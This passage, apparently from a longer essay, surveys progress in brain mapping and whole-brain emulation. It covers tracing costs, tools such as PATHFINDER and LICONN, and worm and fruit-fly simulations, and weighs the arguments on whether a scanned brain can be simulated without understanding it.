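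Where two axons touch and the membrane between them is blurred, the image alone may not show which axon a voxel belongs to. But if the record shows a thin tube entering the window from the left, the network can give a high probability to the voxels straight ahead and a low one to those in the neighbouring axon, because it has learned from human tracings that such tubes usually continue in much the same direction. The filling stops when no likely continuation remains at any edge of the window. The program then picks a new seed and skips the voxels it has already filled.

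During training, the software adjusts the network's numerical weights until the network's output matches tracings made by people, so nobody writes rules for what a membrane looks like or how an axon bends. The same general method produced deep learning's successes in other fields.

Automation was essential at this scale. Jain and Januszewski (2018) noted in *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* that a cubic millimetre of brain can produce more than 1,000 terabytes of images. Zanichelli and colleagues report that manual tracing took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron in early dense reconstructions. Correcting an automatic tracing of a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes.

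### The maps so far

| Map | Year | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | About 300 | Far below 1 | Over ten years, traced by hand |
| Adult female fruit fly, whole brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | About 140,000 | 0.0175 | Fully proofread after years of work |
| Human temporal cortex, sample (H01) | 2024 | About 16,000 | About 1 | About 100 neurons fully proofread |
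| Mouse visual cortex, sample (MICrONS) | 2025 | About 120,000 | 1 | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2025 | 166,000 | No figure | Years of checking and annotation |

The worm figures combine data from several individuals, because Sydney Brenner, John White and their colleagues pieced the first map together from different animals. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that the work on the fruit fly took over a decade. Proofreading 140,000 fly neurons at 20 to 30 minutes each would take one person about 22 to 34 working years, which is manageable for a large collaboration.

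The mouse sample is larger than the fly brain but much less complete. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said it was no use asking for the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain. The New York Times (2025) recalled his remark when more than 100 scientists published both for a mouse, in a dataset of 1.6 petabytes. Software found 523 million synapses in the sample, but most of its neurons have been traced only in draft. Tracing about 1,500 of them thoroughly took years and more than a million manual corrections, according to E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping methods.

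As of the 2025 report, nobody had densely reconstructed a larger piece of mammalian brain. Groups were working towards volumes of 10 cubic millimetres, 2–3% of a mouse brain. A complete reconstruction of a larval zebrafish brain may come sooner. Researchers recorded activity from about 70,000 neurons in one fish and then imaged the same brain. Asimov Press reported that they expected to finish its wiring diagram in 2026.

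The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals, but that price doesn't apply to mammals. A pyramidal cell, a common type of large neuron in the mouse cortex, takes about 40 hours to proofread even if people correct only its local branches. At $10 an hour, that costs $400 before overheads.

### What a whole mouse brain would cost

In 2023 Wellcome, a British foundation that funds medical research, published a plan for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

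In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) adds about $800 million for alignment and segmentation, and says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total. But his figures give 86% at the lower estimate and 95% at the upper one. In either case, eliminating the cost of running the microscopes would barely reduce the total.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that manually proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. That averages three hours per neuron, compared with 40 hours for a pyramidal cell. Pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace, so the average should be lower, but nobody has proofread enough of a mouse brain to know by how much. If every neuron took 40 hours, the total would be about 1.3 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the Wellcome report for a cost of "upwards of $1 billion",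 much lower than the range of $7–21 billion. The range is more informative, and even that could be too low.

### Whose hours PATHFINDER counts

PATHFINDER, a system from Google and collaborators at the Janelia research campus, aims to reduce the largest expense. It first segments the images into fragments that are unlikely to contain merge errors, then generates many possible ways to join them. Another neural network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, scores how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. An axon that suddenly doubles back or has a second cell body gets a low score.

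In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested the system on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex. They report a tenfold drop in errors and proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. One co-author is Kenneth Hayworth, who in 2012 proposed cutting a brain into millions of pillars.

Asimov Press describes PATHFINDER as a tool that can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue an hour. A later Google result makes it more likely that this is the speed of a person correcting PATHFINDER's output, though the description sounds like the speed of a machine. If it were a machine's speed, a project could proofread faster by buying more machines.

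In April 2026 Google Research announced that adding artificial neurons to PATHFINDER's training data had reduced its errors by 4.4%. The company said this would save 157 person-years of manual proofreading on a mouse brain. We can compare that with the hourly figure. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹¹ cubic microns:

5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours.

At 2,080 working hours a year, this is about 3,580 person-years, and 4.4% of 3,580 is 157. The match is so close that it is probably not a coincidence. So even with the system, one mouse would still require thousands of person-years of human work.

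The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. An 84-fold gain implies an earlier speed of 800 cubic microns an hour (67,200 divided by 84), at which a mouse brain would take about 300,000 person-years. If the starting point is Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years, the improvement is about 28-fold. That is still very large, but it comes from one set of high-quality images, and other groups have yet to show that they can match it on ordinary ones.

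We can scale these numbers to a person using the brain volumes in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), where a human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. The table's imaging figures are for 10-nanometre voxels and the most advanced electron microscopes, which split their beam into 91 and scan at an effective rate of up to 200 million voxels a second.

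| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Imaging | 79 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Proofreading at Wellcome's rate | 100,000 person-years | 240 million person-years |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | 3,580 person-years | 8.6 million person-years |
| Cost of the PATHFINDER row at $10 an hour | $74 million | $180 billion |

Mapping a mouse brain is feasible on these figures. Twenty microscopes could image it in four years, and the proofreading would cost about as much as a large scientific instrument. The proofreading would cost several times more at the hourly rates of about $34 to $100 implied by Wellcome's estimate.

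A human brain would need some 19,000 microscopes and 860,000 proofreaders for ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues give 30,000 microscopes, which allows for slower scanning. Tracing would have to become at least another hundred times cheaper before one country or company could reasonably consider it. Max Schons, writing for Asimov Press, estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, even with software doing nearly all the proofreading. His forecast of tens of billions for a complete human emulation by the late 2040s therefore also depends on further price cuts.

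Specialists disagree about whether the data would be manageable. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, calls electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the amount of data. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, while the world's total digital storage in 2025 was roughly 16 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful because new compression methods shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would leave about 19 exabytes. The largest technology companies could probably store that much, and storage looks like the obstacle to a human map that money could most easily overcome.

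### Light microscopes and coloured neurons

Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, could reduce the cost further. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse for tracing axons. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by swelling the tissue before imaging.

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, a method that combines expansion with a stain for all proteins and resolves details of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. djbinder extrapolated from this demonstration to a human brain. Imaging a mouse brain at LICONN's speed would take about 370 microscope-years, or five years with 74 microscopes. The microscopes are fairly cheap, and many laboratories already own them.

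The team traced neurons with the same flood-filling networks that others use on electron microscope images. Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* reports an automatic reconstruction of nearly a million cubic microns of mouse cortex, again the size of Merkle's cube. In a smaller piece of hippocampus, the researchers checked all of the roughly half a metre of fibres and found they could follow them. This is good evidence that expanded tissue keeps the necessary detail, at least over short distances. Nobody has yet expanded and traced anything close to a whole mouse brain, where distortion and uneven swelling could build up over much longer distances.

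E11 Bio hopes to reduce the need for tracing. Its method, PRISM, uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags. Technicians expand the tissue and stain the tags in several rounds, giving each neuron a colour barcode. If a section is missing, software can match the fragments on either side by their barcodes without following the fibre across the gap.

With 18 tags, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible codes. If the codes were spread evenly over a mouse's 70 million neurons, about 267 cells would share each one. Cells with the same code would seldom be neighbours, so the codes would still settle many doubtful cases, but tracing an axon from one end of the brain to the other would need more tags. Payne expects to reach millions or even billions of combinations.

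Getting the tags into the neurons may be harder. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the better viruses for delivering genes through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. A neuron may also carry less of a tag at the end of its axon than in its cell body, which could make the two appear to have different codes.

In December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the previously expected cost. His plan requires barcode diversity and imaged volume to grow about tenfold every year. The forecast deserves some caution, because E11 Bio was looking for partners at the time and its evidence was a pilot study of part of a mouse hippocampus. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) still described whole mammalian brains as far out of reach.

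### Whether this was only engineering

Most of this progress counts as grind rather than insight, in Armstrong and Sotala's terms. Microscope makers went from one electron beam to 61 and then 91, and mapping teams cut more sections and hired more proofreaders, none of which required a theory of how brains think.

But scaling up the methods of 2008 would never have been enough. Expansion microscopy and flood-filling networks were inventions that no one could have scheduled. The strict claim that known techniques only need to be scaled up has therefore failed for scanning. A weaker claim has held up well, which is that researchers could always say what was too slow or expensive and could tell at once when an invention helped.

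The record also weakens the claim that emulation is easy to forecast. In 2023 Wellcome expected a mouse map to cost billions and take up to 17 years. By 2026 Schons thought three recent advances could allow one to be finished in about five years for $100 million. The change favours the supporters, but a cost estimate that can change about a hundredfold in three years is not very reliable. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody can yet draw a precise trend line for improvements in tracing, because studies differ in computing power, image quality and the neurons they try to reconstruct.

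Deep learning creates another difficulty for the argument, because the hardest part of scanning improved as a result of advances in AI. Supporters had treated emulation and AI as competitors and expected AI to be slower. In *Autoproof* (2025), a model trained on people's corrections to the male fruit fly map attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons without human review, saving about four years of a proofreader's time.

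The newest tools are related to the most capable AI systems. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, collected 716,485 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps and used them to train a vision transformer, an image-processing version of the networks behind large language models. They still call proofreading the step that limits the field. PRISM also depends on neural networks to interpret its colours.

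Hanson has a partial defence. He said in 2016 that deep learning would be useful for rare, very large problems with plenty of data, and brain tracing is one of them. A network that can follow an axon is also a long way from general intelligence, so tracing could succeed while engineered AI stalled. But brain emulation and engineered AI are no longer independent. Without further progress in machine learning, a human connectome would probably stay unaffordable. Progress fast enough to make tracing a human brain cheap has a good chance of benefiting engineered AI first, because engineered AI doesn't have to wait for thousands of microscopes.

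### What the images leave out

Even a perfect tracing of electron microscope images gives only part of what an emulation needs. The grey images mostly show membranes and dense clumps of protein. They reveal little about which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors receive it, or how many ion channels of each type a neuron has. They also tend to miss gap junctions, which are about 2 nanometres wide and connect cells electrically.

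Expansion microscopy can recover some of this, because technicians can wash swollen tissue with fluorescent labels for particular proteins. The LICONN team labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and one that marks gap junctions. They also trained a network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce how many labels a larger brain needs. Payne says PRISM can detect more than 20 separate signals, including ion channels and markers of cell type, and suggests combining it with methods that read the RNA in each cell.

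The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of labels. Imaging a human brain within a year would produce about 600 terabits a second in one colour and 18,000 in thirty colours, before compression. Nobody knows how many labels would be enough. Schons says that modelling a neuron's activity accurately might take hundreds.

Synaptic strength is harder to obtain. Researchers can estimate it from the size of a synapse, as Hayworth argued, and counting the synapse's receptors should improve the estimate. But to measure directly how strongly one neuron drives another, they have to stimulate the first and record the second while both are alive, and they can't do this for every pair in a mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose making such measurements on a large scale in worms, flies and young fish, then mapping the same animals' wiring and molecules. If researchers can learn to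 predict a synapse's strength from its appearance and chemistry, they could apply the rule to larger brains that they can study only after death.

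## 2008 to 2026: whether a scanned brain can be simulated without understanding it

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. An adult has 302 neurons, biologists have had a map of their wiring since 1986, and a home computer can run a model of that size. If emulation took only a scan and well-studied component models, somebody should have emulated the worm long ago, but nobody has. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts with little success, though it argues that the task is now possible.

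Slow imaging can't explain this failure, because researchers already had the worm's wiring diagram. The worm is therefore a test of the contested claim in the argument for emulation, that researchers can turn a map into a working copy without knowing how the nervous system works.

OpenWorm, an open-source project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from its ion channels up to its movements. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had recorded the electrical activity of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the programmers took other values from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell to food, find a comfortable temperature or learn, as real worms do. In February 2026, OpenWorm (2026) published a roadmap for expanding its 302-neuron simulation to a complete organism of 959 cells, though most of the design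 documents were still drafts.

BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, has a narrower goal and gets further. Its makers simulated 136 neurons in fine detail and linked them to a body with 96 muscles. They checked five neurons against electrical recordings and gave the others values based on neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm senses its surroundings and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls it a model of one specific kind of behaviour rather than a digital twin of the worm's nervous system. It is also weak evidence for copying from a scan, because the modellers fitted the connection strengths to the activity they wanted to reproduce.

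### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well a worm's wiring predicts the flow of signals between its neurons. They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They aimed a light pulse of up to half a second at one neuron, watched the others for 30 seconds, and moved on to the next. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

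Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, showed a response reliable enough to pass the team's strict statistical test. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass than pairs linked only through other neurons, so the wiring diagram helped predict responses. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no wired path to them.

A signal can take many indirect routes, so the team also simulated the whole network, using synapse counts for the strengths of connections and gene activity to decide which ones excite and which inhibit. They scored the simulation with a standard measure of fit:

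*R*² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)².

The model scored below 0, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair. The researchers then had a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the diagram, without adding new connections. The fit improved but was still poor, so better measurements of the known synapses would not have made this model accurate.

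The diagram omits signalling by neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that a neuron can release into the surrounding fluid. They drift to any nearby cell with the right receptor, so they need no synapse. When the team stimulated a neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing connections, three types of neuron responded that should have stayed quiet according to the wiring. The responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. The same comparison identified 53 pairs of neurons that probably communicate only through neuropeptides, some in under a second.

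Neuropeptides can't be the whole explanation, because the wiring-based model still fitted the mutants badly, though better than it fitted normal worms. Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment. The worms were immobile during recording, and the added genes had slowed their crawling when free to a fifth of normal speed or less. The simulation also relied on assumed timescales that could be wrong. Drifting molecules may matter less in a large brain, where they have further to go. None of this explains away the RID result, which doesn't depend on the simulation.

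Biologists have since drafted a map of the worm's "wireless" links by combining data on gene activity with laboratory tests of which peptides act on which receptors. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* describes this map. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides. Modellers have started to test their models against the signal measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does this for a small core of neurons that control forward and backward movement.

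### Missing measurements or missing understanding

Supporters of emulation blame a shortage of measurements. Max Schons writes in Asimov Press that the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no current software can follow all the shapes its body makes. He thinks critics who cite the worm wrongly assume that a small animal is easy to emulate. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also vary between worms of the same age, so combining one worm's wiring with another's activity is risky.

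Sceptics think the worm shows that people don't understand nervous systems well enough to know what to measure. For decades modellers treated the synaptic map as the natural starting point, but it turned out to lack a class of fast signals.

Randi and colleagues' work partly supports both sides. They found the missing signals through a systematic survey, without a theory of how a worm decides where to go, as supporters of the argument would hope. But they could interpret the result only because other biologists had already worked out which peptides and receptors each neuron makes. There is no agreed explanation for the poor fit that remains in the mutants, so nobody can say which measurement would remove it.

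### A fly brain with one rule for every neuron

The fruit fly has given supporters better news. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire connectome into a working network. *Mechanistic bridges* puts its size at 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron follows the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage *V* drifts back towards a resting level while inputs push it up or down:

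*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*ᵣₑₛₜ) + input.

When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant used for the whole brain. It is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts the sign from the electron microscope images.

The researchers simulated sugar signals in the taste neurons and let the activity spread. They used the model to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. This is the best evidence so far for Hanson's side, because the researchers made these predictions by applying a single crude rule to a map, without first working out the circuits.

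The success is also narrow. Schons notes that the team kept most of the simulated brain silent so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and that the model can't fly, learn or court a mate. The review *Connectomes* points out that the model needs information missing from the map. Mistakes in predicting a neuron's chemical type carry over into whether the model treats it as excitatory or inhibitory, and the true relation between synapse count and strength is probably not linear.

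Lappalainen and colleagues found another way to supply missing values in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system, then set the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses by training it to detect motion, much as engineers train any neural network. The trained network predicted how particular cells in real flies respond to what the flies see, without being fitted to recordings of those cells.

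This approach replaces measurements with knowledge of the circuit's purpose. The team could choose a sensible task because biologists already knew that this part of the fly detects motion. Sandberg and Bostrom had recommended starting with the retina for a similar reason. For most areas of the human cortex, nobody could name a task precise enough to train on, so the method works best where researchers already understand what the circuit does.

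### Putting the fly's brain in a body

In 2026 several groups were connecting fly connectomes to simulated bodies, and some people called the results brain "emulations" or "uploads". Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd model that connected a roundworm's connectome to a fly's body. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network learned by trial and error to convert the worm's motor signals into commands for the fly's six legs.

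The simulated fly body, connected to a model of a worm's brain, walked like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so none of the worm's wiring evolved for walking. The trained network between brain and body had learned to produce the walking, and Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain equally well. A video of a simulated fly walking naturally is therefore almost no evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

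In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training nothing. They took a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and gave every neuron the values from Shiu's model. Two fixed rules linked the network to a simulated body. One turned smells and looming objects into sensory signals, and the other turned the activity of leg neurons into steps.

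The simulated fly walked around walls and reached 95% of 32 odour sources. The team then shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they excited or inhibited. With shuffled wiring, the fly reached only 18%, and a random walk at the same speed reached about 7%. The comparison shows that the measured wiring contributed to the fly's success, which the worm-fly hybrid could not show. But the researchers wrote the rule for walking themselves, and it reverses the direction of turning. Stronger signals to the legs on one side turn the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards the side on which experimenters activate the steering neuron.

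Before adding the body, the team had tested 15 pathways with known functions against pass criteria written in advance. Seven passed. For instance, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and a bitter taste suppressed it. A pathway generally carried its signal if it supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input.

Some of the failures had identifiable causes. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump, failed to activate the jumping muscle's neuron because the map leaves out the gap junctions that also connect the two in a real fly. When the researchers added an electrical link by hand, the pathway worked. In the model, any odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells, compared with 5–10% in real flies. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the figure into a realistic range. An important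 inhibitory neuron also excited its targets in the model, because software had misclassified its chemical type.

In each case, the researchers could recognise and repair the fault because earlier experiments had shown what the real circuit does. They needed to know that few Kenyon cells respond to an odour, but not why. This is a modest form of functional understanding, and fly biologists have a great deal of it. Anyone debugging a human emulation would have far less of this knowledge.

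The simulations differ most in how modellers obtained the values that a connectome doesn't supply:

| Simulation | Wiring used | Source of the missing values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm (2024) | Part of the worm's nervous system | Fitted to recorded activity | Zigzag movement towards a chemical |
| Shiu and colleagues (2024) | Whole fly brain | One simple rule for all neurons | Mostly correct predictions about feeding and grooming |
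| Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) | Fly visual system | Training on motion detection | Correct predictions of how visual cells respond |
| Minnick and colleagues (2026) | Fly brain and nerve cord | Copied from Shiu's model | Finds odour sources, passes 7 of 15 pathway tests |
| Brunton and colleagues (2026) | Worm wiring in a fly's body | Simple assumptions, with a trained link to the legs | Realistic walking with no biological meaning |

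None of these comes close to the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation. They require at least 90% of the neurons, full learning and regrowth of connections, several interacting chemical systems, and each neuron modelled as several compartments.

### Why the same wiring can produce different activity

A small calculation shows why a perfect map might not be enough. Suppose a neuron excites others that excite it in return. A scan gives the strength of this loop, *w*. It doesn't give the neuron's gain, *g*, which is how strongly it responds to a given input *I*. The neuron's steady activity *r* is then

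*r* = *g*(*I* + *wr*), which gives *r* = *gI* / (1 − *gw*).

If *w* is 0.8 and the input is 1, a gain of 1 produces activity of 5, while a gain of 1.2 produces activity of 30. A 20% error in one unmeasured number therefore makes the answer six times as high as it should be. Brains contain enormous numbers of such loops, so small errors in the component models can cause large errors in the simulation.

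Different values can also give the same result, so a model can match every recording and still respond wrongly to something new. A neuron with a gain of 2 and a loop strength of 0.3 settles at five times its input, as does one with a gain of 1 and a loop strength of 0.8. Someone who recorded only their steady activity couldn't tell them apart. But if a drug halved the strength of both loops, the neuron with the higher gain would fall to about 2.9 times its input and the other to about 1.7.

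Prinz, Bucher and Marder found the same thing in a realistic circuit. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), they simulated about 20 million versions of a small network that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach, varying the properties of its neurons and synapses. Versions with very different neurons and synapses produced nearly identical rhythms.

This partly supports the argument, because if many settings work, a copy needn't match the original exactly, as Hanson argued from the stability of brains. However, a model that matches the rhythm may still have the wrong settings, and its differences from the original may appear only when conditions change. An emulation that has to live and learn for years will face many untested conditions.

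In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied how far a map of a network's connections determines its activity. They created an artificial "teacher" network, then trained a "student" with the same connections but unknown neuron properties to imitate it. With the connections alone, the student's activity often differed greatly from the teacher's. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons was enough to make the rest of the student's activity match.

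This result is encouraging because nobody expects to record every neuron in a large brain. But it is most useful when the model already has the right general form. A student model that omits neuropeptides, trained on a teacher model that includes them, might fit the recorded neurons by giving the unrecorded ones false properties.

### When a simulation fails

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, objects to the plan of measuring each type of neuron, adding the wiring and running the model. Byrnes studies how brains work for the sake of AI safety. He thinks the simulation will fail at first, leaving "a bad model and no clue how to fix it", because people who don't know what each part is for will have no way to find the fault.

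One of his examples is milk release. When a mammal suckles her young, neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. The physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades trying to reproduce these bursts from the properties of the neurons. The cells appeared to have no synapses or electrical junctions between them, so it was unclear how they synchronized their bursts.

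In a computer model from 2008, the neurons pulse together because they release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. These chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue and coordinate the cells. A modeller who assumed that signals leave only through axons would have built a network that never pulsed. Leng's colleagues knew that pulses were missing, but Byrnes thinks someone who didn't know what these cells were for would have had a much harder time.

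Byrnes's other detailed example concerns learning. An animal that eats a new food and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future, but not if the sickness comes within a few minutes or after several days. He cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that offers a mechanism. A new taste starts two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex, an area involved in taste. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the meal. One lasts until about three hours after the meal, and the other until about eight. Signals of nausea presumably act on the neurons during these processes.

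The same stimulus will affect such a neuron differently depending on what the animal ate earlier that day. If researchers measuring the neuron's responses assume that only the last few seconds matter, their data will look like noise, and collecting more of the same data won't help. Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes affect ordinary thinking, which concerns him more than whether an emulation can learn to dislike a food. For example, they might make it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one from the day before.

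To illustrate his general point, suppose researchers suspect that a model may have left out any of 20 biological features, and that three of them are essential. If the simulation works only when all three are present, adding any one feature alone will not improve it, and there are 1,140 sets of three to try. Researchers who know what each circuit does can test each one separately and may find the omissions one at a time.

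Byrnes also doubts that a brain has few types of parts. About 20,000 genes have to specify everything in the body, which limits how many different circuits the brain can have. He estimates there are at most a few thousand circuits to understand. Neurons and synapses come in so many odd varieties that copying a brain without understanding it might require researchers to study about as many things as there are circuits.

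Byrnes still wants a human connectome, and considers it the slow and expensive part of the work. He would use it to discover how the brain's learning methods work, and rescan if the first scan had missed something. This would undermine the claim that emulation comes first, because people who understood those methods could build a brain-like AI without copying anyone. He expects any period with emulations but no such AI to last a couple of years at most.

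His examples show that brains contain unexpected mechanisms, but they are weaker evidence that copying requires a full explanation. Leng's group had to know that the neurons pulsed, which a recording could have shown, but not why a regular pulse suits a nursing mother. The difficulty is getting such recordings for a whole brain, over hours as well as seconds.

### Measuring more, or training a copy on recordings

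Some neuroscientists accept Byrnes's examples and conclude that they should measure everything. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, propose starting with the entire worm. Researchers would run several kinds of experiment on the same animal, then combine data from many animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a related 2023 proposal to work out each worm neuron's response by stimulating the others, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

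Measuring everything in the worm is the most direct way to find out whether modellers have failed to simulate it because of missing data. If a complete set of measurements produced a simulated worm that behaved normally in new situations, the case for copying without understanding would become much stronger. But current recordings are short. Randi and colleagues recorded each worm for up to 40 minutes and looked for responses within 30 seconds, so they would have missed anything like the hours-long process behind taste aversion. Even researchers who set out to measure everything have to decide how long to record and which chemicals to label.

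A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests skipping the biology. The commenter would use a laboratory full of cameras and sensors to record a mouse in great detail, then train an artificial neural network to make a digital mouse behave like the real one. Another network would learn to predict the right settings for an individual from a brain scan. Training would capture the effects of oxytocin or slow chemistry without anyone having to identify them, provided that they showed up in the recordings.

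Simeon and colleagues tried something similar in 2024 on a small scale, without the body. They trained networks on neural activity from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, and the predictions held up for at most about 20 seconds. For one kind of network, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. If this trend continued, predictions six to nine times as long would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that links worms' neural activity to their movements and can predict how a worm will move from recordings it wasn't trained on. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model treats them as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known, so it doesn't need the wiring.

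These methods have the kind of metric supporters want, because researchers can plot error against data and estimate how much more data an improvement would need. However, a network trained to imitate outputs is a simulation in the strict sense, like the language model trained on a diary, and may go wrong in situations the recordings don't cover. It could still do useful work, but the project would then have become a form of engineered AI trained on brain data.

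### Moods, motives and consciousness

In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum argues, first on biological grounds, that a connectome can't determine a person's psychology by itself. Serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit without altering the connectome. Experiments suggest that every neuron and synapse in the worm is subject to them. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, and a drug can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes without changing the wiring.

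Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a computer could have one. Mandelbaum says they can keep this view by accepting that the important roles lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps in its chemistry. But an emulation would then need far more detail, and he thinks it would be unworkable at the level of single molecules. The alternative he offers is a biological theory of consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block has defended. On this theory, experience depends on the particular machinery of living brains, so software could copy the behaviour but not the experience. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the theory is true, only that nobody has ruled it out.

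The biological part of this argument is a good objection to uploading a bare wiring diagram, but it has less force against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose workshop participants mostly expected to model synaptic states, membrane voltages or signalling chemicals as well. Several levels of detail between the wiring diagram and the single molecule might be enough, and the fly results suggest that a coarse level works for some simple behaviour.

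Mandelbaum also argues that an emulation without feelings might do nothing, and imagines it as a giant calculator that nobody knows how to motivate. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation with no experiences might have no desires and no reason to act. If beliefs have to work together with desires to count as beliefs, it might not have beliefs either.

An emulation that felt nothing would sit idle only if it omitted the processes that produce motivated behaviour. In a person, hunger or ambition makes certain neurons fire, and those neurons move muscles. An emulation that reproduced this activity accurately would reach for simulated food whether or not it felt hungry. If it did not, it would be missing a mechanism and would have failed as a copy of the brain's behaviour. Consciousness matters a great deal to people who hope to survive as software, but the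 argument that emulation could produce human-level machine intelligence does not depend on it.

### Data as the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that brain models "remain severely data-constrained". Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of normal speed. But the wiring was mostly guesswork. Schons points out that the team extrapolated it from a medical scan of one author's head, which was a million times too coarse to show a single cell.

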